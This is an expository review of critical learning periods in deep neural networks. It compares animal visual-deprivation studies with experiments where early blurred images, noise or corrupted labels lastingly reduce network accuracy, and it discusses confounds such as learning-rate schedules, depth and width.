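# Critical learning periods in deep neural networks

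## Critical periods in animals and the basics of training a network

A neural network that starts training on blurred photographs can end up worse at recognizing sharp ones than a network trained only on sharp photographs, and long further training on sharp photographs may not close the gap. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) first demonstrated this in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*. They trained classifiers, networks that sort images into categories, on small photographs of ten kinds of object. A control network trained only on sharp images. The other networks began with blurred copies, then switched to the sharp images for as long as the control had trained. Networks that switched early caught up with the control, but those that switched after about 40 to 60 passes through the images did not, and the worst made up to three times as many errors as the control.

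They called this effect a critical period, after a phenomenon biologists had described in animal vision about half a century earlier. The animal experiments show what the term means and what kind of evidence is needed to apply it.

### Losing sight early and late in life

Many children born with a cataract, a clouding of the lens, still see badly after a surgeon removes it, even with the right glasses. In the early 1960s the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied how far the wiring of the visual system depends on early experience. They stitched one eyelid of young kittens shut for the first three months of life, which let some light through but no shapes. Wiesel (1981) recounted in *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* that the kittens were blind in that eye afterwards. The fault seemed to lie in the visual cortex, the region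 of the brain where signals from the two eyes meet, because most cells there now responded only to the eye that had stayed open. Mitchell and Maurer (2022) report in *Critical Periods in Vision Revisited* that 84% of these cells respond to either eye in normal cats.

Three months of the same treatment had no effect on an adult cat, though Mitchell and Maurer point out that only one was tested. By 1970 Hubel and Wiesel had found that kittens became vulnerable around the fourth week, stayed highly vulnerable until the sixth to eighth week, and were no longer vulnerable by the end of the third month. Later studies, which used few animals, put the end of this period somewhere between eight months and a year.

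Monkeys showed the same pattern. Wiesel reported that closing one eye for a few days before six weeks of age substantially shifted the balance between the eyes. In the second year, this took months of closure, and in a six-year-old adult, a year and a half of closure had no obvious effect on the cortex. One monkey had an eye closed for nine days at three weeks of age, then lived for four years with both eyes open. It slowly regained some use of the eye, but acuity in that eye stayed at less than half that of the other, and most of its cortical cells still did not respond to the eye that had been closed. The monkey also developed a squint, which Mitchell and Maurer think may have held back its recovery.

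The human counterpart is amblyopia, or lazy eye, which is poor vision, usually in one eye, caused by unclear or unequal images in childhood. These can result from cataracts, a squint or a difference in focus between the eyes. Recent systematic reviews cited in *Binocular Vision Anomalies* estimate its prevalence at about 1.4%. An adult who has had a cataract for years generally sees normally once it is removed, but a cataract in one eye at any point in roughly the first ten years of life can permanently reduce acuity, and the loss is greater the earlier the cataract starts. The usual treatment is glasses where needed and a patch over the better eye. *Brazilian best practice guidelines for amblyopia diagnosis and management* describes this treatment as mostly effective before the age of seven, but notes that the amblyopic brain keeps more plasticity after that age than doctors once assumed.

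A critical period is a stretch of development in which a temporary deficit does lasting harm that the same deficit would not do later. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) applies essentially this definition to both animals and artificial networks. Neuroscientists often distinguish critical periods from sensitive periods, in which experience also has an unusually strong influence but later experience can still undo its effects. In *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025) define a critical period solely by the closing of its window and the permanence that follows.

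It is hard to show that these effects are permanent, however. In later experiments, kittens with one eye shut from near birth to four months of age recovered a substantial part of their acuity, and covering the good eye early enough could shift the cortex back towards the deprived one. In both animals and networks, calling a deficit "lasting" means only that it has persisted under the remedies researchers have tried.

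### Weights, layers and gradient descent

A neural network is a long formula with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. The formula is divided into layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple rule to each sum (a common rule replaces negative values with zero) and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The number of layers is the network's depth, and "deep" networks have several or many. In an image classifier, the first list holds the brightness values of the pixels, and the last holds one probability for each category. The lists in between are the network's representations of the image, which typically encode edges and fine texture in early layers and larger shapes and whole objects in later ones.

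Training starts from random weights, and a new network's answers are no better than guesses. A loss function turns the quality of an answer into a single number. For classifiers the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct category:

L = −log p(correct category)

If the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives it 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Gradient descent then lowers the loss by small steps. The gradient, ∇L, records for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and the update moves each weight the other way:

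w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here w are the weights and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Computing the gradient over the whole training set for each step would be slow, so in practice each step uses a small random batch of examples. This is called stochastic gradient descent. Achille and colleagues used batches of 128 images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 training images. One full pass through the training set, called an epoch, therefore takes about 390 steps.

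Large steps help early on, when the weights are far from any good setting, and small steps help later with fine adjustment, so most training follows a learning rate schedule. In the main blur experiments, the learning rate began at 0.05 and shrank by 3% after every epoch. After 100 epochs it was about 0.0024, a twentieth of its starting value. A network that gets its first sharp images at epoch 100 therefore has to adapt to them with much smaller steps than a network that had them from the beginning.

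Two further ingredients are common. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, which changes the update to

w ← w − η (∇L(w) + λw)

with a small constant λ (0.001 in the main blur experiments). Data augmentation alters the training images at random, for instance by shifting them a few pixels or mirroring them, so that the network rarely gets exactly the same input twice. Both are forms of regularization, a general name for measures that discourage a network from merely memorizing its training examples.

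A network can memorize its training images, so researchers measure training accuracy and test accuracy separately. Training accuracy is the share of correct answers on the images used for training, and test accuracy is the share on images held back from training. Test accuracy measures generalization, and it can be poor even when training accuracy is perfect. The harm in the blur experiment is a loss of test accuracy on sharp images.

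### What an experiment has to show

A low final score after an early deficit is evidence of a critical period only if the harm depends on when the deficit occurred, remains after ample training on good data, and does not come simply from the network having seen fewer good examples than the comparison network.

Testing the effect of timing requires a deficit of fixed length that starts at different points in training. If a researcher blurs the images from the first epoch and varies only when the blur ends, the result might just reflect how long the blur lasted. Achille and colleagues therefore also applied a 40-epoch window of blur at different points in training, and measured the network's sensitivity at each starting point as the drop in final accuracy. Sensitivity was highest in the early phase of rapid improvement and close to zero later. Late windows also need plenty of clean training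 after them, or blur near the end would look harmful only because the network had no time to recover. Animal studies have rarely used such a controlled design. Some kitten studies kept eye closure to a constant 10 to 12 days, or four weeks, at different ages, but Mitchell and Maurer note that no study of the monkey visual cortex has held the duration constant over a wide range of ages.

To show that the harm remains, the experimenter has to keep training on good data until accuracy stops improving. Achille and colleagues allowed 160 epochs of clean data after the blur, and *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), a study of networks with two inputs, allowed 180. But accuracy can also level off because the schedule has already cut the learning rate so low that each step is tiny. In that case, the network stopped improving because of the schedule rather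 than the blurred images.

Achille and colleagues held the learning rate constant throughout training and still found a critical period, over a longer time scale, so a falling learning rate is not necessary for the effect. But their constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the usual starting value, so the experiment did not test whether the network would stay impaired if it could take large steps again once the sharp images arrived. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reset the learning rate when the deficit ended and found that this removed much of the gap. Any claim that early damage is permanent is therefore incomplete without the learning rate schedule it applies to.

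The amount of good data is the easiest of the three to get wrong. Suppose every network trains for 160 epochs in total, and one spends the first 60 on blurred images. It then gets only 100 epochs of sharp images, while the control gets 160, and it could score lower for that reason alone. Achille and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every network 160 epochs of sharp images and adding the blurred epochs on top. The networks that started on blurred images trained longer than the control and still did worse.

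Hubel and Wiesel stitched both eyes shut in some kittens and one eye shut in others. The kittens with both eyes shut had less visual experience, so if lack of experience alone caused the damage, they should have been more impaired. Their cortical cells were abnormal, but responded far more than the other group's cells did to the deprived eye. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that disuse alone could not account for the damage and proposed that the two eyes compete for connections in the cortex.

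### Forgetting, and learning that is merely slow

Critical periods are easy to confuse with catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data badly damages knowledge or skills that a network already had. The term has been in use since the late 1980s, and *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes it as poor performance on old examples. In a critical period, old data hurt performance on new data. The blur experiment is concerned with how well the network classifies sharp images, not whether it can still classify blurred ones. Complete forgetting would have helped, because a network that lost every trace of the blurred phase would be back at random weights, and from there 160 epochs of sharp images are enough for full accuracy.

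The two problems also require different tests. Researchers detect forgetting by measuring performance on the old task before and after the new training. They detect a critical period by comparing performance on the new task with that of a network trained on it from scratch.

Dohare and colleagues make the same from-scratch comparison in their work on loss of plasticity, which is more closely related to critical periods. They trained networks on thousands of equally difficult image tasks, one after another. The networks reached up to 88% correct on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little better than a linear model, and sometimes worse. That decline builds up over a very long sequence of changes, while a critical period concerns how early a single change comes. "Plasticity" has two meanings in this literature. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning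 Under Nonstationarity?*, distinguish networks that can no longer fit new training data from networks that fit the new data well but generalize poorly from them. They place critical periods in the second group, as part of the broader category of primacy bias.

Slow learning can look like lasting damage if a researcher stops the experiment too soon. An extreme example is grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples, does badly on test examples for a long time, and then begins to generalize with no change in the data. Lyle and colleagues study grokking in networks that learn to add numbers modulo 117 and train on a fifth of all possible pairs. Nearly all of these networks fit their training pairs within about a thousand steps, but the runs last a million steps because good test accuracy can come that late. A researcher who looked only at the first few thousand steps might well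 conclude that the network could not generalize.

Something similar happens with forgetting. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on two sets of invented biographies and then on new biographies only. When the new answers overlapped with the answers in only one of the old sets, recall of the other set collapsed and then partly recovered, although the model never trained on that set again. Recall of that set later declined permanently. Someone who measured recall only at the lowest point of the collapse would have concluded that those facts were lost.

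Achille and colleagues found that, under the learning rates they tried, the gap outlasted as much good data as an undamaged network needed to reach full accuracy. They write that the impairment persists however much additional training follows, but 160 epochs cannot support that stronger claim, because no finite run can rule out a later recovery.

Measuring too early can also miss damage. If doctors treat a cataract in one of a baby's eyes within the first months and then patch the good eye for long hours, the treated eye often has normal acuity for that age at twelve months. Mitchell and Maurer report that from about the age of two, the treated eye begins to fall behind other children's eyes, showing a deficit that could not be measured a year earlier.

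## Blurred images early in training

Achille and colleagues blurred training images to imitate the effect of a cataract. They shrank each CIFAR-10 photograph from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8, then enlarged it to its original size. The blurred images keep the colours and rough layout of the scene but lose nearly all edges and texture. A network can still learn from them, because a grey shape on a blue background is more likely to be a ship or an aeroplane than a frog.

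Most of the experiments used a convolutional network with nine layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters, here mostly 3 by 3 grids of weights, across its input and records how strongly each spot matches each filter. The first layer's filters work directly on the pixels, so they determine which edges and textures the later layers can use.

### Ending the blur at different times

Each run used blurred images for t₀ epochs, then sharp ones for another 160. The learning rate kept falling through the switch without being reset. Lasting damage appeared when t₀ exceeded about 40 to 60 epochs. Pawlak later reproduced the pattern in a different network, with accuracies about one percentage point lower than the original ones.

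Accuracy fell gradually as t₀ grew. Achille and colleagues take this as evidence against the explanation that blur traps the network in a bad solution. If it did, they argue, each network would either escape and recover fully or stay trapped and do badly. But this argument assumes a single bad solution. A range of solutions, each slightly worse than the last, would also produce a gradual decline.

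Part of the problem is visible in the first-layer filters. In the control network, many of them responded to abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. A network trained only on blurred images had only smooth filters, which respond to broad patches of light and dark. When the blur ended after the critical period, the filters stayed smooth, and the network never developed filters to pick up the fine detail now present in every training image.

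### Sliding a window of blur through training

The sliding-window runs kept the length of the blur at k = 40 epochs. Achille and colleagues defined the sensitivity at epoch t as

S_k(t) = E(t, t + k) − E₀

where E(t, t + k) is the final test error of a network with blurred images from epoch t to epoch t + k, and E₀ is the final test error of the control. A sensitivity of zero means that the network recovered completely.

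Sensitivity peaked around epoch 30 and then fell. The experiment was designed for comparison with kittens that had an eye closed at different ages, and the two curves look much alike.

The falling learning rate probably accounts for some of this. Steps in a window that starts at epoch 100 are about 5% as large as those in a window that starts at epoch 0, so the blur can change the weights far less. But the steps are largest at the start of training, so the schedule does not obviously explain why the peak comes 30 epochs later.

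A more likely reason is that networks make little use of fine detail in their first epochs. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientTrain++*, trained an image classifier on unaltered photographs and tested it at intervals on copies with the fine detail removed. Early in training, it did as well on these copies as on the originals, and it did better on the originals only later. If the CIFAR-10 networks learned in the same order, blur in the first few epochs removed information that they were not yet using.

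### Upside-down images and random noise

Turning every image upside down or permuting the labels for the first part of training did networks no lasting harm. A large change in the data late in training therefore does not always leave a network permanently worse.

Achille and colleagues found a critical period only for deficits that alter the low-level statistics of the images, such as how much brightness varies from one pixel to the next. Turning photographs upside down leaves these statistics unchanged and did not produce a critical period. A network trained on upside-down photographs still has plenty to relearn when it is switched to upright ones, since it has only seen skies at the bottom of the picture and legs at the top. But the edges are equally sharp in both, so the early filters remain useful, and most of the change can take place in the later layers, which combine edges into objects.

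As a counterpart to complete sensory deprivation, they also replaced the photographs with patterns of random noise, each with its own label. The patterns contain no clue to the labels, so the network can lower its loss only by memorizing which label belongs to which pattern. They did not use blank images because a network quickly learns a trivial response to a constant input and then cannot train on anything else.

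Noise is a more drastic deficit than blur, since a blurred photograph of a ship still contains some information about ships and noise contains none. Yet early training on noise did less lasting harm than early training on blurred images.

One possible explanation is that smooth filters, which are enough to classify many blurred images correctly, remain moderately useful when the sharp images arrive. By then the later layers depend on these filters, and a small change to one of them may disrupt those layers before it brings any benefit, so gradient descent tends to refine the existing solution. After training on noise, the memorized patterns are useless for photographs, so the loss is high and there is no working solution to preserve.

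This cannot be the whole explanation, because a network trained on upside-down images recovers even though its solution presumably also half works on upright ones. It also seems to matter whether the old solution is wrong in its low-level or high-level features. Blur removes variation between neighbouring pixels, while noise contains a lot of it. Achille and colleagues found that networks trained on noise relied more on their lower layers and networks trained on blur relied more on their higher ones. They suggest that this made it easier for the noise-trained networks to reorganize. However, the three deficits differ in several ways at once, so these experiments cannot isolate which difference matters.

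### Changing the network and the training recipe

The falling learning rate is the most obvious alternative explanation for the main result. After 60 epochs the rate is about 0.008, a sixth of its starting value, and it continues to fall. If training switches to sharp images at that point, the learning rates over the next 160 epochs add up to about a sixth of the control's total.

But the critical period also appeared at a constant learning rate, so a falling rate cannot be the only cause in these networks. *A critical period for developing face recognition* also found a critical period in networks that learn to recognize faces, but explains it fully by the learning rate. The two findings are compatible if a falling rate is one of several things that can end a critical period. The constant-rate results are hard to reconcile with the stronger view that the learning rate explains critical periods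 in general.

The optimizer made little difference. Networks also had a critical period when trained with Adam, a popular alternative to plain stochastic gradient descent that scales the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. So did a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before, with no sliding filters. It had five hidden layers, narrowing from 2,500 to 500 units, and learned to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, an older and easier dataset. This network was trained with a constant learning rate and no weight decay, so the effect doesn't require convolution, natural photographs, a changing learning rate or weight decay.

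Another possible cause is that the training signal no longer reaches the early layers. Gradients pass backwards through the network from the output, and in deep networks they can shrink to almost nothing on the way. If that happened during the blurred phase, the first filters would stay smooth because nothing was changing them. Achille and colleagues found evidence against this. ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with shortcut connections that help gradients reach the early layers, also had a critical period. And when they measured the gradients in their main network, blur did not shrink those reaching the first layers late in training, and if anything seemed to enlarge them.

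Stronger weight decay made the critical period longer and less sharp, possibly because it slows training and so prolongs the phase in which the network's features are still forming. Given the MNIST result, weight decay does not cause the critical period. But the figure of 40 to 60 epochs applies only to one training setup, and it would change with a different penalty or learning rate, even for the same network and images.

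Depth had a larger influence. Achille and colleagues trained networks of increasing depth with a constant learning rate, so that the schedule would not interact with the architecture, and found that early blur impaired the deeper ones more. The same group's later paper on networks with two inputs, *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, also found that permanent impairment grew with depth.

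The original series, however, varied width as well as depth. Each step up added two layers and doubled the number of filters in the layers that followed, so the deepest networks were also the widest and had by far the most weights. Larger networks of this particular design were more vulnerable, but the difference cannot be attributed to depth alone.

Width on its own may well have the opposite effect. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) varied only the width of simple fully connected networks. They trained the networks first on images with random labels, then mainly on a different dataset with correct ones. Narrow networks ended up clearly worse than equally narrow networks that had started on the correct labels. The gap shrank sharply with width and nearly disappeared in the widest networks.

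Harwani and Zheng also compared which units were most active at the end of each phase. These units overlapped more in narrow networks, which fits the idea that a small network has to repurpose units it has already committed, while a large one can use others. Random labels are a different deficit from blur, and every fourth update in the second phase still used randomly labelled images, so the experiment did not test recovery on purely good data. The results are still a reason not to assume that bigger networks in general are more fragile. Modern networks are both deeper and wider than those of 2017, and depth and width appear to have opposite effects on fragility.

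### Larger images and vision transformers

All the blur experiments described so far used tiny images and a few related types of network. A 32-by-32 photograph has little detail, and shrinking it to 8 by 8 destroys most of what identifies the object. These experiments don't show whether early blur has the same effect with ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Networks usually train on ImageNet crops of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image.

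Several groups have trained networks first on degraded versions of such images, mostly to save computing time or make the networks more robust. These experiments share a weakness as tests for critical periods, because the network with the early deficit trains for no longer in total than the control and so gets fewer epochs of good images. This can exaggerate the lasting harm but cannot easily hide it, so if that network does as well as the control, the result is stronger evidence against lasting harm than it would be in a fair comparison.

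Wang and colleagues provide the clearest case of a network doing equally well. They trained DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and lets each patch draw on information from all the others. A convolutional network instead slides small filters across the image. For the first part of a 300-epoch run, they removed fine detail from the ImageNet training images, using three strengths of filter. The control, trained on unaltered images throughout, reached 80.3% accuracy.

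| Epochs with filtered images (of 300) | Strongest filter | Medium filter | Weakest filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 80.3% | 80.4% | 80.6% |
| 150 | 80.1% | 80.2% | 80.6% |
| 225 | 79.4% | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| 300 | 78.3% | 79.6% | 80.0% |

The network with 150 filtered epochs trained on full-detail images for only half as many epochs as the control, yet finished within 0.3 points of it. Judging by the CIFAR-10 experiments, a deficit lasting half of training should have been very harmful.

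But the deficit here was much weaker. Even the strongest filter leaves about as much detail as an 80 by 80 pixel image can hold, which is more than an undamaged CIFAR-10 photograph has. A network trained only on images blurred this much still reached 78.3%. Since the blur could do little damage, the experiment shows that mild blur is harmless to a vision transformer, but it doesn't show that vision transformers have no critical period.

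A stronger deficit did cause damage in another transformer. In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used DINOv2, which trains vision transformers on unlabeled images. They trained on downsized images for 150 epochs and on full-size ones for another 50, then froze the network and measured how well a linear classifier could sort images using its representations. The images came from ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories.

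Starting with images of 112 by 112 pixels gave 78.4%, almost the same as the 78.6% that a network trained on full-size images had reached after 250 epochs. Starting with 96 by 96 gave 77.2%, and starting with 64 by 64 gave only 70.6%, which is also below the 73.5% of a network trained on full-size images for the same 200 epochs. The harm appeared when images were reduced to somewhat more than a quarter of their original width, close to the exact quarter in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

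The low score could reflect a critical period in the vision transformer, but it has other possible explanations. The network may have needed more than fifty epochs of full-size images to recover. It also had to adapt to a different input format. It cuts images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 64-by-64 image yields only 16 patches, each covering a large part of the scene, while a full-size image yields 196. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low score to an insufficient learning signal at low resolution. They also reset the optimizer's running averages at the switch, which might have helped the network adapt. Settling the question would require continuing the run on full-size images until accuracy stopped rising.

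On the full ImageNet dataset, with a larger transformer and training that began at half resolution, their method reached 76.2% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for the control. The control trained for 250 epochs and the other network for 200, so the 1.6-point gap is weak evidence of lasting harm.

Early blur does consistently reduce the accuracy of convolutional networks trained on larger images. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025) began with heavy blur and reduced it in stages over the first fifth of training. On ImageNet-100, the error of a ResNet-18 on sharp images rose from 13.1% to 15.2%, and that of the deeper ResNet-50 rose from 11.0% to 16.0%. The larger increase in the deeper network fits the earlier finding about depth, though each figure comes from a single run. Error also increased with the severity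 of the blur. For ResNet-18, it was 14.2% with half the initial blur and 17.5% with double.

Some of this loss of accuracy has nothing to do with timing. To keep the networks from forgetting how to handle blurred images, Raj and colleagues kept blurring about a fifth of the training images after the initial phase, so the networks never had a period of training on only sharp images in which to recover. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, they also mixed in the same share of blurred images throughout training. Error on sharp images was 5.4% with no blur, 6.2% with this constant mixture, and 6.6% when the heavy blur came first. By that comparison, more than half of the added error came from using blurred images at all, and the rest came from concentrating them at the beginning.

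One CIFAR-10 result from Raj and colleagues is hard to explain. When they blurred all images for 20 epochs and then switched abruptly to sharp ones for the remaining 180, error reached 20.2%, nearly four times that of normal training. In the experiments of Achille and colleagues, networks recovered from 20 epochs of blur. Raj and colleagues attribute the high error to catastrophic forgetting of the blurred phase, but forgetting how to classify blurred images should not make a network worse at sharp ones after 180 epochs of training on them. Until someone reproduces the figure, it should be treated as weak evidence for either side.

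### What the networks gain

Unlike the original experiments, the studies on larger images also tested networks on corrupted images. Raj and colleagues used 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, fog and frost. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early blur raised the error on sharp images from 5.2% to 6.9% but lowered the average error on corrupted ones from 25.0% to 18.8%. The researchers accept the critical period account of accuracy on sharp images but object to treating early blur as purely harmful.

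In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated the development of human sight more closely. Their images started out blurred, with weak colour and low contrast, and improved gradually on a timetable that runs from birth to age 25. They trained a ResNet-50 on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. A network trained on a mild version of the timetable reached 65.0% accuracy on sharp images, compared with 63.0% for a control trained on sharp images throughout. A stronger version lowered accuracy by 4.3 points.

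Both versions made the network rely more on shape when classifying objects. When an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the control classified it by shape in 34% of cases, the mild version in 70% and the stronger one in 83%. A network that received the same degradations in random order relied less on shape, so the order of the images contributed to the effect. Lu and colleagues found the same shift towards shape in vision transformers. Blur alone raised reliance on shape only to 41%, while reduced contrast alone raised it to 73%.

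Early blur can also have a lasting effect on networks trained on the full ImageNet. In *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha (2025) trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on blurred images for 50 epochs and then on sharp ones for another 50. On sharp and blurred test images combined, this network did better than networks trained on only one kind of image or on sharp images first. Lowering the learning rate at the switch to sharp images preserved somewhat more of its performance on blurred images, with gains of up to 6 percentage points. Networks with other training orders also gained a little from the lower rate, so part of the improvement came from better optimization.

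These effects do not require the blur to come first. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Raj and colleagues, the average error on corrupted images was 18.0% for the network with blurred images mixed in throughout training and 17.6% for the one with heavy blur at the start. Vogelsang and colleagues note that earlier studies of object recognition found mixed training more effective than a progression from blurred to sharp images.

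## Corrupted labels early in training

Blurring degrades the training images but not their labels. Researchers have also done the reverse, training networks on sharp photographs with incorrect labels before switching to correct ones. Whether this does lasting harm depends on how the labels are wrong. Three different deficits often go by similar names, but an example with five images is enough to distinguish them.

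| Image | Correct label | Permuted labels | Random labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cat | cat | ship | frog | cat |
| Second cat | cat | ship | truck | dog |
| Dog | dog | frog | ship | dog |
| Ship | ship | cat | truck | ship |
| Frog | frog | dog | cat | frog |

Permuting the labels renames whole categories. If all cat images are labeled "ship", for example, the network still has to learn what cats have in common. Random labels remove this shared structure because each image gets its own random label, which stays the same in every epoch, so the network can only memorize the images one by one. With noisy labels, most images keep the correct label and a fraction get a random one.

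*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that ordinary networks can fit CIFAR-10 perfectly at every level of label noise, from none to fully random. The noise level slightly overstates the share of labels that change, because a random label is sometimes right by chance. With K categories and a noise level of p, the expected share that changes is p − p/K (*Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, 2025), so 50% noise on CIFAR-10 changes about 45% of the labels.

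### Renamed categories

In the experiments of Achille and colleagues, final accuracy stayed roughly level however long the labels had been permuted. The structure of the last layer explains why. Let φ(x) be the list of numbers that the earlier layers produce for an image x. The last layer gives each category c the score

s_c = v_c · φ(x) + b_c

where v_c is a list of weights and b_c a constant. A network that has learned to call cats "ship" keeps its cat-detecting weights in v_ship. Moving each v_c and b_c to the right category would correct every answer without changing any earlier layer. In their nine-layer network, that means rearranging about 1,900 of some 1.6 million weights.

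Gradient descent adjusts all the layers at once rather than swapping weights in this way, but a good solution is close by, and the network already has the features that lead to it. A network trained on permuted labels gets nearly everything wrong right after the switch, yet it recovers, so a high loss at the switch can't be enough to cause lasting damage.

### Memorizing random labels

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) found the largest losses in accuracy, in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They copied the training images, blanked out a random share of the pixels in each copy, and gave every copy its own random label. They trained a network on these copies until it had memorized them or stopped improving, then trained it on the original images with correct labels for up to 350 epochs, starting at a learning rate of 0.1.

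They ran the second phase with and without three common additions: data augmentation, weight decay and momentum, which adds a fading sum of earlier steps to each new one. These are the test accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs:

| Additions when training on correct labels | From random weights | After random labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
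| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

With no additions, both networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but the one that had started on random labels scored almost 29 percentage points lower on the test images. The gap appeared across four architectures and four datasets, and reached about 40 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. With all three additions, the gap disappeared or nearly did.

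Liu and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved during the second phase, as a multiple of the size of the final weights:

d = ‖w_start − w_end‖ / ‖w_end‖

For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, d was about 0.2 without the additions. The network fit the correct labels with small changes to the memorizing solution. With all three additions, d was about 12. That can only happen if the starting weights were more than ten times as large as the final ones, so most of this distance comes from removing the old weights.

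They conclude that regularization, rather than any built-in preference of gradient descent for simple solutions, steers networks away from bad ones. The table supports this only in part. Momentum alone closed almost the whole gap, and it does not penalize complexity. At the usual setting of 0.9, momentum makes steps that keep going in the same direction about ten times larger, so larger steps may account for some of the recovery. They acknowledge that an unusual schedule or a very large learning rate might also rescue plain gradient descent. The high starting rate alone did not rescue it, although Pawlak found that resetting the rate removed much of the damage from blur.

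These results are evidence of lasting harm but not of a critical period, because the random labels always came first. The study did not include a sliding-window test like the one with blur.

### Faster learning after random labels

Random labels can also speed up later training. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels. They then replaced its last layer and trained the network on 25,000 different images.

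With five random categories in the first phase, the network learned the second set faster than a network starting from scratch. With fifty categories, somewhat larger initial weights and a shorter first phase, it learned the second set more slowly than one starting from scratch. Speedups were common across a few thousand further runs with varied settings, while slowdowns were rare.

"Faster" means that training accuracy rose sooner. In both VGG16 settings, final test accuracy on correct labels was lower after random labels than from scratch, so the same early phase can speed up training and still reduce final accuracy. Maennel and colleagues saw this loss when training with momentum but without augmentation or weight decay, a combination that left a gap of only 0.2 points in the table above. Momentum therefore doesn't always prevent the loss. Their learning rate started at about a tenth of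 the rate used in the table's study, and the smaller steps may partly explain the difference.

They attribute the head start to the early layers. A first-layer filter covers a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers. Neighbouring pixels tend to vary together, so patches differ a lot in some respects, such as overall brightness, and very little in others. Random labels contain no information about which patterns matter, but training on them still fits the filters to the ways patches vary.

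The covariance matrix Σ_x describes this variation among patches, and Σ_w describes the variation among filters. For idealized inputs, Maennel and colleagues proved that the two matrices end up sharing their principal directions. If v is such a direction for the patches, then

Σ_x v = σ² v and Σ_w v = τ² v

so the filters vary along the same directions as the patches, only by different amounts. To test whether this causes the speedup, they threw away the trained filters of a small network and drew new ones at random from a distribution with the same covariance. The new filters gave the same speedup, within measurement error.

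They then built starting filters for three layers from the images alone, without labels. After 100 steps of training on correct labels, test accuracy was 40%, compared with 31% from an ordinary random start. After 1,000 steps, the lead had shrunk to three points, 56% against 53%.

The slowdown comes from the later layers. As the network memorizes, units in these layers respond to fewer and fewer images, and in the slow case many of them began to output zero for every image right after the switch. Such units receive no gradient and can't recover, so the network has less capacity for the new task. Widening one layer from 64 to 1,024 units reduced the problem.

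*On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) builds on the finding that networks trained on corrupted labels generalize poorly, even though their middle layers still hold a good deal of information about the true categories. Much of what such a network needs to generalize may therefore survive a period of training on corrupted labels.

Early training on random labels can also speed up later learning without teaching the network about the inputs. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied tasks such as sparse parity, in which the input is 20 values of +1 or −1 and the label is the product of six of them. Networks that trained first on a small set with random labels and then on a large set with correct labels learned the true rule much faster than networks trained only on the large set. The speedup was about the same when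 the small set had correct labels.

The cause is the relative size of the layers' weights. In a simplified model with a single unit, the output depends on a·(w · x)², where w holds the first-layer weights and a is the second-layer weight. The gradient for w is proportional to a, which starts close to zero, so w hardly changes at first. In a small sample of N examples, chance correlations push a away from zero at a rate of about 1/√N, whether or not the labels are correct. Choosing better starting sizes for the weights by hand closed the gap on the parity task. Maennel and colleagues had rescaled each VGG16 layer's weights to their original size after pretraining to exclude such effects, so the two speedups are separate.

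### Partly wrong labels

Fully random labels teach a network almost nothing about the categories, but partly wrong labels teach it something, which may make the damage harder to undo. In systems that learn by trial and error, the training targets are often wrong at first and improve gradually. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) imitated this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. All labels were wrong at the start, a fixed number became correct after each epoch, and from epoch 1,000 the network trained for another 1,500 epochs on correct labels only.

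After early training on incorrect labels, a network's test error levelled off at 19.2%, compared with 14.8% for a network trained on correct labels throughout. Redrawing the incorrect labels every epoch gave a test error of 16.8%. Training error was about 0.2% in every case, so all the networks fit the correct labels closely. The learning rate was constant, which rules out a falling learning rate as the cause of the higher test error.

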